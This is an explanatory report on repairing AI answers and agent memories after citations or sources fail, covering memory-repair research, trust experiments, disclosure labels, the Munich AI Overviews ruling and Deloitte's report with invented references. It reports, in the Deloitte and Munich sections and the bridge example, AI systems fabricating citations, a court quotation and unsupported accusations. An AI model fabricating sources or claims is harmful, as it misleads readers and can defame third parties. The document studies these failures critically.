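This also affects the contamination figures, because Choudhary used the audit to decide which search results were bad. The 0.4% covers items that the model would no longer produce. The share of queries that return something unsupported could be higher, and nobody has yet checked the items against the sources by hand.

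Choudhary tried hiding the earlier conclusion from the model, in case seeing it made the model more likely to answer yes. The model then kept more merges, apparently because it relied on how the names looked and on its prior knowledge. A builder needs the ordinary support check from earlier sections to find out whether the surviving sources support an item. This check matters most when the law requires someone's information to be erased, since the model may be able to supply that information from memory.

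### Incomplete records

Any system of this kind depends on what it has recorded. *MemTX* (2026), which describes another system for repairing agent memory, lists among its limits that "a derivation never written down is never repaired".

Tether reports that the model recorded 99.8% of the dependencies when the user stated them in the same session as the check. When the dependencies came up in a different session, the share of failing objects that the agent published rose from 0.3% to between 9.4% and 22.1%.

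The record doesn't have to be complete. In the main experiment by Chae and colleagues, only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact were wrong after the correction. They asked a model to record only the memories that materially supported each conclusion. In the longest chains of reasoning, its records led to only about half of the dependent conclusions, but across all chain lengths they led to 95% to 100% of the wrong ones. Random records with the same number of links led to only about two-thirds of the wrong conclusions.

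The model's records worked because they almost always included at least one complete support set. Suppose the system records only {1, 2} for the conclusion that bridge traffic is within the limit. If source 5 is withdrawn, nothing needs to change. If source 2 is withdrawn, the program works out the conclusion again using the count in source 5, and the conclusion stays. The missing set adds work but causes no error, as long as the program checks all the remaining sources. A program that deleted the conclusion without rechecking it would lose a true one.

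These tests used invented facts and simple logical rules. In a separate test with chains of lookups, where every step was necessary, leaving out links saved almost nothing.

### Let a program trace the links

A model given the whole history may still fail to identify which conclusions stand after a source is withdrawn. *RECON* (Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi, 2026) tested this with long invented case files in which, for example, a laboratory sample turns out to be contaminated or a witness retracts a statement. The model has to say which conclusions fall and which survive on independent evidence. None of the 16 systems answered more than 22.4% of the questions correctly. Accuracy was still only 54.6% with the true dependencies supplied in place of the case file.

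Those scores combine six kinds of question, only one of which involves withdrawn evidence, so they don't show how well models do on that kind alone. But a few lines of code can check whether anything has been removed from a support set, so there's no good reason to leave that check to a model.

### Hiding first and repairing afterwards

Repairs take time, and an agent may use a bad item before the program reaches it. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) therefore withdraws everything built on the failed source before repairing any of it. A repaired item returns only after it passes a check and the items it depends on are back. In the paper's tests, exposure to invalid memories was between 69.8% and 94.3% in systems without such repairs and zero with them, but the program had complete records of what each item came from.

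A system can hide a stored item without erasing it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, give each memory one of four states: active, needs verification, historical only or superseded. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the Sydney address shouldn't guide restaurant suggestions, but it still answers a question about where the user used to live. A hidden copy of a retracted claim is similarly useful to an auditor as a record of what the system once stored, though the law may require its deletion.

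If the publisher of source 2 retracts its traffic count, a careful order of work would be:

1. Hide every stored item with a recorded link to source 2.
2. Restore the items that still have a complete support set, if an audit has shown that this kind of record is reliable.
3. Derive the others again from all the remaining sources, and run the support check on the results.
4. Restore those that pass, starting with the ones that other items depend on.
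5. Search the saved model inputs for source 2, to find items whose links nobody recorded.

### TRACE and changes that nobody announces

A retraction notice identifies the source, but facts often change without anyone mentioning what depended on them. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that leaves a team and returns after the others have changed the plans. The agent's saved itinerary was accurate when it left but may now list the wrong hotel.

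TRACE first removes items that the log explicitly records as replaced, revoked or expired. It then looks for updates that undermine an item without mentioning it, as when a new destination makes a train recommendation useless. A broad scan proposes possible conflicts, and a verifier judges each one. TRACE withholds stale items rather than rewriting them, and gives the agent what remains. If too little is left for the agent's open tasks, it blocks or resets the return.

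The researchers tested it with three models:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| ManBench-Return (a mix of valid and stale memories) | Kept 92.6% to 98.3% of valid information and rejected 98.4% to 99.5% of stale information |
| STALE Type II (unannounced changes) | 52% to 89% overall accuracy, 18.5 to 27.5 points above the best of five simpler methods |
| Memora (explicit replacements) | No consistent gain |

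On a smaller set of questions from STALE, the source of the earlier example of the cyclist with a broken leg, TRACE used about 2.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as the simpler methods. CUPMem, a system that updates memories as new information arrives, did better still, with 80.6% accuracy compared with TRACE's 58.9%, but it used about four times as many tokens as TRACE. TRACE's accuracy fell from 73.3% in the early group of cases to 43.3% in the late group. The groups differ in how long the agent was away.

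The Memora result suggests that TRACE would add little when a retraction identifies the withdrawn source and the system has recorded that source's links to stored material. TRACE is more useful for changes that nobody has linked to the stored material.

### MemShift: finding the problem and fixing it

Finding an affected item helps only if the system can then correct it. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests finding and correcting separately, using a year of invented emails, meetings and other records for each imaginary person. The memory stores facts, such as the person's employer, and values that must be calculated, such as a list of contacts who meet the person's own definition of "important". The test then revises or deletes records, changes a definition, switches the model that writes the memory, or exports the memory to another product.

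For the items whose right answer has changed, the share that the memory gets right is:

share right = (1 − m) × r + m × a

Here m is the share of changes that the memory misses, r is the share of re-derived items that are correct, and a is the share of missed items that are still correct. After a change of definition, a memory that missed every change had 7.5% of the affected calculated values correct. Another memory detected nearly every change and used the model Qwen3.5-9B to re-derive the values, but only 6.7% were correct. The scores are almost the same, but the first memory needs to detect more changes, while the second needs to re-derive values more accurately.

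The researchers built a memory called HoldMem to measure how much detection and repair each contribute. They could turn detection on or off and choose the repair method. One method, exact recomputation, uses rules they wrote themselves, so its results show roughly the best that repair could do.

| Share of all changed items answered correctly | No detection | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted records, model repairs | 9.0% | 58.2% |
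| Deleted records, exact recomputation | 18.8% | 73.1% |
| Changed definitions, model repairs | 26.9% | 27.1% |
| Changed definitions, exact recomputation | 64.7% | 91.6% |

Detection accounted for most of the improvement with deleted records, the closest case to a withdrawn source. The right response there is usually to stop giving the old answer, which is easier than calculating a new one. When definitions changed, detection barely helped until the repair improved.

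Better models can repair more stored material. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 91.8% of the calculated values that had changed right when it received every relevant record, compared with 50.0% when it received only a selection. Supplying every record took up to 44,357 tokens per value. Having Qwen write small programs to do the calculations also helped, but those programs often returned values from deleted records, so a repair program should first check that its source still exists.

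The detection in the table responds to any new event in a data source, so it rechecks nearly everything. A narrower version monitored only records related to those the model had cited. It worked well for deletions but missed 16.9% of changed items after records were revised and 32.4% after definitions changed. Most of the misses involved new records that the model couldn't have cited when it wrote the item. A stored list of bridge closures has the same problem when the council announces a new closure, because none of the list's existing sources has changed. Support sets don't help either, since they show only what an item loses when a source is removed.

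Xu and colleagues also tested six existing memory systems on shorter histories. After deletions, these systems got 32% to 47% of the changed items right. A keyword search of the current records, with no stored memory, got 60%. The systems weren't all scored on the same items, so the comparison is rough. Still, a builder who expects frequent withdrawals may do better to store fewer conclusions and go back to the sources each time.

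## Telling the reader that support was removed

A builder who can't find a new source for a claim, and doesn't want to delete or rewrite it, can keep it and tell the reader that its citation was removed. This is called disclosure. Its value depends on whether readers see and understand the message, because it adds no evidence and corrects no errors.

### Five versions of sentence 3

Sentence 3 of the bridge answer cited [7], a source that doesn't exist. Suppose the program has deleted the marker and has not found the council notice that confirms the closure. The reader could see any of these:

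| Form | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Silent removal | It closed for repairs in 2021. |
| General warning | It closed for repairs in 2021. *(Below the whole answer: AI can make mistakes. Check important information.)* |
| Mark on the claim | It closed for repairs in 2021 (unsupported). |
| Reason for the removal | It closed for repairs in 2021 (no source found: the original citation pointed to a source that doesn't exist). |
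| Visible change history | It closed for repairs in 2021 (edited). *(On clicking: 3 December, citation [7] deleted because the answer has only five sources. Wording unchanged.)* |

Removing a duplicate citation without telling the reader is fine, because the claim still has its evidence. Doing the same for sentence 3 hides the only sign of a problem. A general warning applies equally to all five sentences, so it doesn't help readers distinguish the well-supported opening date from the unsupported closure date.

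A mark on claims whose support was removed distinguishes them from other claims, and giving the reason for the removal also helps the reader decide what to do next. A change history is most useful to auditors and to people who read the answer before the edit. Deloitte put a correction notice in its revised report for readers like these.

A builder can briefly state in the text why support was removed and link to the claim's history. The reason should be in words, because a colour or a pop-up box may disappear when someone copies the sentence into an email.

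### Three reasons that need different words

| What happened | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| Sentence 3: a search found nothing that gives the date | No source found for this date |
| Sentence 2: the publisher of source 2 retracted its traffic count | Source withdrawn: the publisher has retracted this count |
| Sentence 4: source 3 gives another figure | Source contradicts this: source 3 gives 9 million euros |

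"No source found" implies that someone searched for a source. If the program only detected a citation to a source 7 that doesn't exist, "no valid source cited" is more accurate.

Readers who see the label "Source withdrawn" know that the source existed and that other reports may have relied on it. "No source found" would wrongly suggest that the model had made up the traffic count. The label should also give the reason for the removal, because readers have reason to doubt the count if its publisher retracted it as faulty, but not if a court deleted the document to protect privacy. If another source independently gives the same count, the claim needs no warning.

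Labeling sentence 4 "no source found" would hide the best evidence against its figure of 12 million. The label would be technically true, since none of the five sources gives that figure, but source 3 gives a different one, and contradicted claims are much less likely to be true than claims a source doesn't mention. The label should link to source 3, even though the filter deleted that citation, so that the reader can compare the two figures.

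Other cases need different wording. If a page blocks the verifier, the notice should read "source could not be checked". The notice for Sentence 5 should read "uses the disputed repair cost", whether or not the sentence's own citation is removed.

Builders should not label a claim false just because a verifier rejected it. In the Leiden repair experiment, human annotators marked no error in about three in five of the claims that the verifier flagged. The label "An automated check found no support" fairly describes what the builder knows.

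### One citation earned as much trust as five

Readers may not notice when citations disappear. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized experiment with 303 people recruited online. Each person asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to at most three sentences. Answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. Some groups got links from a search on the answer, and others got random links from earlier participants' questions.

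Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant. If the same is true of filtered answers, the bridge answer might seem about as trustworthy with two citations as it did with five.

Random links raised trust less than relevant ones did. In the regression, citations added 0.39 points, but random links reduced that gain by 0.27, leaving about 0.13 over no citations. That small gain is weak support for the abstract's claim that trust rose even with random citations. The analysis also treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, so it probably overstates how certain the differences are.

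Participants checked a citation in only 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers that had citations. Even this figure is generous, since holding the mouse over a citation number to see the web address counted as checking. Those who checked tended to trust the answer less, possibly because doubt had made them look. Seeing a random link didn't measurably lower their trust in later answers.

Participants in the experiment saw citations attached to whole answers and were never told that a citation had failed. The experiment therefore shows that a builder can't count on readers to discover a problem, but it doesn't show how readers would respond to a label pointing it out.

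### What users vote for

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied a website where people asked two anonymous AI search systems the same question and could vote for the better answer. The site collected 12,652 votes in seven weeks. Answers with more citations tended to win.

A language model compared each cited page with the claim beside it in about 800 conversations. The researchers then estimated how strongly each kind of citation was associated with winning votes. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so users barely distinguished between them. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

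These are correlations, and answers with more citations may have been better in other ways. Still, a builder who tunes a citation filter to user votes could easily end up keeping irrelevant citations because people like seeing them.

Miroyan and colleagues also compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search, hiding the search version's citations so that they wouldn't sway the vote. The two versions did about equally well over 544 comparisons, but users preferred the search version on factual questions. The researchers suggest that answers based on the web tend to contain precise dates, names and statistics. A claim keeps those details when its citation is removed, so "closed for repairs in 2021" may still persuade a reader.

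### Experiments with warnings and uncertainty

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment on a sample representative of the US population. Some participants saw AI search results with highlighting that showed how confident the system was, which is closer to a mark on the claim. The highlighting made them less willing to trust and share the information, whether the confidence was high or low. If labels on claims whose support was removed work the same way, they could reduce trust in true and false claims alike.

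Expressing uncertainty in words has worked better. In a study by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

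A warning may also fail to undo the influence of a claim that someone has already read. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010) tested this with news reports in which a later message retracted an earlier detail, and found that people often kept relying on that detail in their reasoning. Reminding people beforehand that the media don't always check facts helped only a little. Explaining specifically that people tend to keep relying on retracted information helped more. Combining that explanation with a plausible alternative to the retracted detail helped most, but some influence remained.

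That is a good reason to put the 9 million figure in the label on sentence 4, because it gives the reader a replacement for the 12 million. The label on sentence 3 may work less well, since there is no alternative date to offer.

### When unmarked claims look safer

Marking some claims can change how readers see the rest. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues showed 5,271 people a mix of true and false news headlines. Some saw warnings on a portion of the false headlines. The warnings modestly reduced belief in the marked headlines, but the people who saw them also rated the unmarked false headlines as more accurate than a control group that saw no warnings did. Some readers seem to have assumed that a headline without a warning had passed a check.

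In a second experiment, 1,568 people decided which headlines they would consider sharing, and the same effect appeared. When the researchers also marked some of the true headlines as verified, the effect disappeared and reversed slightly, presumably because people could now see that an unmarked headline might not have been checked.

In a cited answer, the effect is partly justified. Take the earlier invented example of 1,000 claims, all with citations, of which 900 are true. The check fails 180 true claims and 60 false ones, and the builder marks all 240. That leaves 720 true claims and 40 false ones without a mark:

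P(true | no mark) = 720 / (720 + 40) ≈ 0.95

A reader who raises their confidence in an unmarked claim from 90% to 95% is therefore right to do so.

Readers may put too much trust in claims that the filter never tested. Suppose the same answers contain another 200 claims that never had a citation, and only 80% of those are true. These claims have no warning either, so a reader may also think each is 95% likely to be true. A surviving citation probably works somewhat like the "verified" mark in the second experiment, but only for readers who notice which sentences have one. A builder who marks claims whose citations were removed should therefore also mark factual claims that never had one, for example with "not checked".

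This extrapolates from news headlines, which are separate items and often about politics. The sentences of an AI answer come from one system and support each other, so the effect could be larger, smaller or reversed. A warning on one sentence could just as well make readers doubt the whole answer.

### Vaquill's "unverified" status

In live chat, the legal research company Vaquill replaces the original answer with the cleaned one, and it doesn't describe any notice of the change. When the answer goes out by email or another connected channel, any correction causes the system to mark the whole answer as "unverified". The company wants the reader to see that a citation has changed, which is better than a silent edit.

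But an answer gets the same "unverified" label whether the filter changed [2,7] to [2], which leaves the claim with a citation, or found that an entire quotation was invented. A lawyer who sees the label can't tell which sentence to check, and has to be equally suspicious of every claim.

The absence of the label may be more misleading. If the bridge answer had no citation [7], the filter would change nothing and would not mark the answer "unverified", even though source 3 contradicts the repair cost. A more precise status would be "1 citation removed, sentence 3", which the program already has the information to write.

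### The case for keeping a marked claim

The main argument for disclosure is that a claim whose citation failed is often still true, so deleting it can deprive the reader of useful information. The reader also knows what they need the claim for and can decide how much doubt to accept. The study of medical questions gives this argument some support, because people made better decisions when the system's answers expressed doubt.

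A notice that support was removed may not help, because few people look at citations and a claim can keep influencing someone who knows it is doubtful. Marking some claims as unsupported can also distort readers' trust in the rest of the answer. Respect for the reader's judgement is a weak reason to leave a claim in if the builder could have checked it in a few seconds and the reader would need an hour.

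The evidence favours giving readers a specific reason over a general warning, but it is indirect. None of the experiments above compared the five forms in the table or told readers that a citation had been removed. A builder with enough users could compare the forms by randomly assigning users to see different ones and asking how likely each sentence is to be true. The sentences should include true and false claims whose citations were removed, along with unmarked claims. The best form is the one that most widens the gap between belief in true claims and belief in false ones, because lower trust alone could mean that people have become suspicious of everything.

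### The Munich decision on Google's AI Overviews

A German court has considered whether links and readers' general caution excuse a false AI answer. In January 2026, Google searches for a Munich publisher's name and the German word for "scam" returned AI Overviews that confirmed the suspicion and connected the publisher with companies accused of trapping customers in subscriptions. On 28 May, Munich Regional Court I (2026) prohibited Google from repeating most of the claims about the publisher and a related company, with fines of up to 250,000 euros per violation.

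None of the linked pages made the connection, and the article listed first didn't mention either company. The court treated this as a strong reason to regard the overviews as Google's own statements, so Google couldn't rely on the rules that protect search engines when they only list other people's pages. Deleting the bad links presumably wouldn't have helped, because the overviews would still have made the unsupported claims.

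Google argued that users could check the links in its AI overviews and knew not to trust AI blindly. Munich Regional Court I replied that a publisher is generally still liable for a statement that readers could disprove with more research. German courts already apply this rule to people who read only the front page of a newspaper, if the headline makes sense by itself. The overviews were complete statements with no hint that they might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check them. The court added that the overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

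The court therefore rejected links and general knowledge about AI as excuses, but it didn't settle what a visible warning would achieve. The official German text, LG München I (2026), describes a menu beside the overview that opened a box with information about the source. The court still found no warning in the overview itself. A general warning below the answer might not have changed the result, because the court thought readers shouldn't have to check everything. A label on the exact claim would be a stronger defence, because the court interprets a statement in the context that readers can see, but it did not have to decide that question.

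Disclosure looks especially risky for claims that damage someone's reputation. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) explains that Google had to prove the damaging factual claims were true, and couldn't. A builder who keeps such a claim and labels it "no source found" would be publishing an accusation while admitting to having no evidence for it. The court also said that Google could have compared the overviews with their sources but failed to do so even after the publishers complained.

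Changing the answer later didn't end the case either. By the hearing, Google's new text expressly warned users not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. The court still saw a risk that the false claims would return, because Google had not given a binding promise backed by a penalty.

The decision is not final. Vetrugno (*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, 2026) describes it as an interim injunction, a temporary order a court can issue before a full trial. Google says it plans to appeal and that the case concerns "specific and narrow errors" (The Decoder, *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview*, 2026). No appeal ruling appears to have been published by early December 2026.

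## The Deloitte report that kept its findings after losing its references

In 2025, a dispute arose in Australia over whether a report's findings could stand after some of its references turned out not to exist. The consulting firm Deloitte had reviewed the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software used to penalize welfare recipients who miss obligations such as job-search appointments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned the review in December 2024 for about 440,000 Australian dollars. Deloitte delivered a short Statement of Assurance in June 2025 and a longer Final Report in July.

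The Deloitte report was a consultancy report with AI-assisted parts, not an answer from a system that retrieves sources and filters its citations. Nobody kept a log of what was removed, and the public record doesn't show which passages a model wrote. So we can't learn from this case how often such errors happen or how well an automatic repair works. But the department later released much of its correspondence with Deloitte, so readers can follow particular claims after their references failed.

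### The false references

On 22 August, a journalist sent the department a list of errors found by Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney. The Final Report cited three works that do not exist: two books attributed to the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them cited on five pages, and an article attributed to Carolyn Adams. It also cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title and, according to the journalist, for a point the article argued against.

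A second set of documents from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations includes Deloitte's own list of corrections, which shows that the first false book was cited on six pages. The documents also show that an official checked some of the footnotes before publication and sent Deloitte a list of broken links on 1 July. The citations of the false book had no web address, so a search for broken links couldn't find them.

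Deloitte replied to the journalist's list the same day, telling the department that the errors were limited to the footnotes and the reference list. Five days later, the journalist asked about a quotation from *Amato v Commonwealth*, a leading case about automated welfare debts. Deloitte had attributed two sentences to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a judge's orders, which have no such paragraphs. Those sentences were in the body of the report, so Deloitte's first assurance was wrong.

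Deloitte called the conflict over Carney "largely academic". It said that he objects to rigid, one-size-fits-all systems, and that the modular software it recommended would allow more individual treatment. Carney's view may therefore be compatible with the recommendation, but that alone doesn't make it evidence for the recommendation.

### The letters of September 2025

Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary of the department, wrote to Deloitte on 8 September that the errors "risk undermining the substance and credibility of the analysis and recommendations". She asked for corrected documents, a statement for publication on how Deloitte had verified the references, and immediate repayment of the final instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11.

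Rishniw also asked Deloitte to correct the record on AI. Deloitte had told the Department of Finance that it used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarize a legal case, and that these tools had probably contributed to the errors. It also said it had told Rishniw's department the cause. Rishniw replied that Deloitte had never mentioned AI as the cause. Her department had agreed to the use of AI tools to help analyse computer code.

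Deloitte answered on 26 September with updated documents and three categories of change:

1. It corrected footnotes and entries in the reference list.
2. It revised the summary of the *Amato* case.
3. It made grammatical and structural edits to the body "to enhance clarity and readability".

Deloitte said none of this changed the findings or recommendations. Tadros and Karp (2025) reported in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* that the department also kept the recommendations. On 14 October, Deloitte (2025) apologized and admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

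### Six citations and one replacement

Rudge noticed that the revised report sometimes replaced a single false reference with several real ones, and inferred that the original claims were not based on any particular source. If Deloitte had used a real work and only got its title wrong, the correction should have been the same work with the right title, which is roughly what happened with the Carney article.

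The number of new references is weak evidence, because an embarrassed editor may add sources to a sound claim. The replacements themselves are stronger evidence. The six citations of the false book gave different page ranges, from 45–6 to 122–5. In August, Deloitte proposed replacing all six with a single book chapter, "Laws for Machines and Machine-made Laws", cited without page numbers. The original ranges span about 80 pages, which is longer than most book chapters.

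The replacement for the false Adams article looks no better. The false title was about lessons from the social security system, while the new title was about the office of Australia's information commissioner. Deloitte introduced the new article with "Cf", meaning "compare", and added a second article by other authors.

The Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte report suspected of containing AI invented quote* (2025) quotes Janina Boughey, who co-wrote two of the works Deloitte offered as replacements. She said they didn't support one of the citations and might support two others, but only in a general way. Burton Crawford agreed and said the new list did not convince her that Deloitte had "simply cited the wrong publications".

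### When two references became nine

In the June version of Deloitte's shorter document, the *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), one sentence says that the review drew on academic literature about administrative law, automation and regulation. Its footnote cites the first false book and an article by Carney. The September version has the same sentence, but its footnote cites nine works.

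The department's notes had proposed replacing this false book with the chapter "Laws for Machines", but the September footnote doesn't cite that chapter. It cites eight different sources alongside Carney.

Two of the nine works also appear in the footnotes of the July Final Report, so Deloitte was already using them before the errors came to light. The other seven appear in none of the July footnotes that the department checked. The sentence describes what the reviewers had read by June, so a suitable article found in September can't support it. Deloitte may well have read all nine in time, but it would take dated notes or files to show that.

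Another footnote in the same document is less troubling. It supports the statement that people must look for work to receive income support. In June it cited a page of the government's social security guide and an article that the department couldn't find. In September Deloitte replaced the article with two others. The guide is probably enough to support such an ordinary claim, wherever the writer first got it.

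Rudge's inference is therefore convincing for the claims that cited the false book, but not for every claim with a new footnote.

### What would settle the dispute

Deloitte and Rudge were partly arguing about different things. Rudge's inference concerns where the claims came from, while Deloitte's assurance concerns whether the findings still hold. Different records would test each:

| Record | What it could show | What it couldn't show |
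|---|---|---|
| Drafting history | Whether a draft cited a real source before anyone used AI on the citations | Whether the claim is true |
| Marked-up revision | Every change to the wording, including in sentences that lost a false reference | Where the original claim came from |
| Claim-by-claim check | Whether the new sources support each claim, and which findings depend on it | Whether anyone had read a source before writing |

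To refute Rudge, Deloitte would need early drafts that cite real works for the disputed claims. Drafts showing that the citations were added after the claims would support him. The released correspondence contains no drafts. Deloitte emailed the department marked-up copies of both documents, with a subject line beginning "Not for distribution", but the released files don't include them.

The department checked each reference in both documents and marked it "Accurate" or "Review required". Its notes cover whether a work exists and whether its title, date and link are right, but not whether the work supports the sentence that cites it. The department also missed errors of the kind it was looking for. It passed two references that placed the same Carney article in different journals. It also passed a citation of pages 96–102 of a book on regulation, and Deloitte later changed the page numbers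 to 88–94.

Press reports that the reference list fell from 141 entries to 127 are also inconclusive. The released correspondence doesn't confirm those figures, although the last footnote in the department's check of the Final Report is numbered 141. A net fall also wouldn't show additions, such as the eight new works in that one footnote.

### Which findings needed the references

Deloitte's position is strongest on findings that rest on evidence other than the removed references. The review found, for example, that 45 people lost their payments after the department had decided to pause such cancellations. The department confirmed this, so the finding doesn't depend on the false reference to a law book. The criticisms of the software rest mainly on interviews and an examination of the code.

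Rudge also told Tadros and Karp that nobody could trust the recommendations because "the core analysis was done by an AI". His evidence was a new passage in the methodology disclosing the use of a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o for "traceability and documentation gaps". The passage shows that AI was used in the technical work, but not that it did the core analysis or got it wrong.

Findings that rely on published research are more exposed to faulty references. Both versions of the Statement cite research as showing that adapting a compliance system to individual cases improves people's engagement and trust. In September, Deloitte replaced a commercial web page in the footnote with three academic works but left the sentence unchanged. Someone would have to read those works to know whether they support it.

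The September conclusion also compares the software's detected error rate, given as under 0.01%, with error rates of 5% to 6.5% in manual data processing. Deloitte says the software's rate is too low to justify suspending the whole framework. The June footnote cited one article and mixed up its authors' names. The September footnote corrects the names and adds three papers, two of them clearly about spreadsheet errors.

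Better references may not rescue this comparison. The known defects affected 1,326 people over five years, and the system handles about 640,000 cases a month. Deloitte doesn't show its calculation, but counting every case in every month gives:

1,326 / (640,000 × 60) ≈ 0.003%

The same 1,326 people equal about 0.2% of the 640,000 cases in a single month. Neither figure is obviously comparable with how often people make mistakes in a spreadsheet, and both leave out errors that nobody detected. A claim-by-claim check should therefore test the comparison as well as the sources for each number.

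### What the correction notice left out

The notice in the revised Statement says that Deloitte corrected citations and improved clarity and readability. The Final Report, as quoted in Fortune (2025), says the updates "in no way impact or affect" its substance. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations described "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes" on its web page *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

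Some of the changes to the Statement don't fit those descriptions. A table in the June version described people in the penalty zone as "persistently and wilfully non-compliant" and attributed the phrase to a legislative instrument. When Deloitte corrected its references for the September version, it kept the phrase in quotation marks but dropped the attribution.

Deloitte also widened a disclaimer. In June, it said that it had not independently verified information from the department. In September, after what it called a comprehensive review, it extended the disclaimer to the academic literature and other outside sources.

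At least one mismatched citation was not corrected. The Statement says the 45 cancellations appear in the framework's public data, but the footnote in both versions cites a different dataset.

The disclosure about AI was also incomplete. Deloitte said it had updated the methodology to record the AI tool that the department had agreed to for technical work. But its list of updates doesn't mention the AI used for citations and the case summary, even though Deloitte had linked that AI to the errors.

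The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced the September version of the Final Report on 3 February 2026 "to address identified corrections", without listing the corrections on the download page.

The list Deloitte sent the department in August gives the page, the footnote, the old reference and the new one. It would have made a better notice with one more column, recording whether anyone had checked that the new source supports the sentence.
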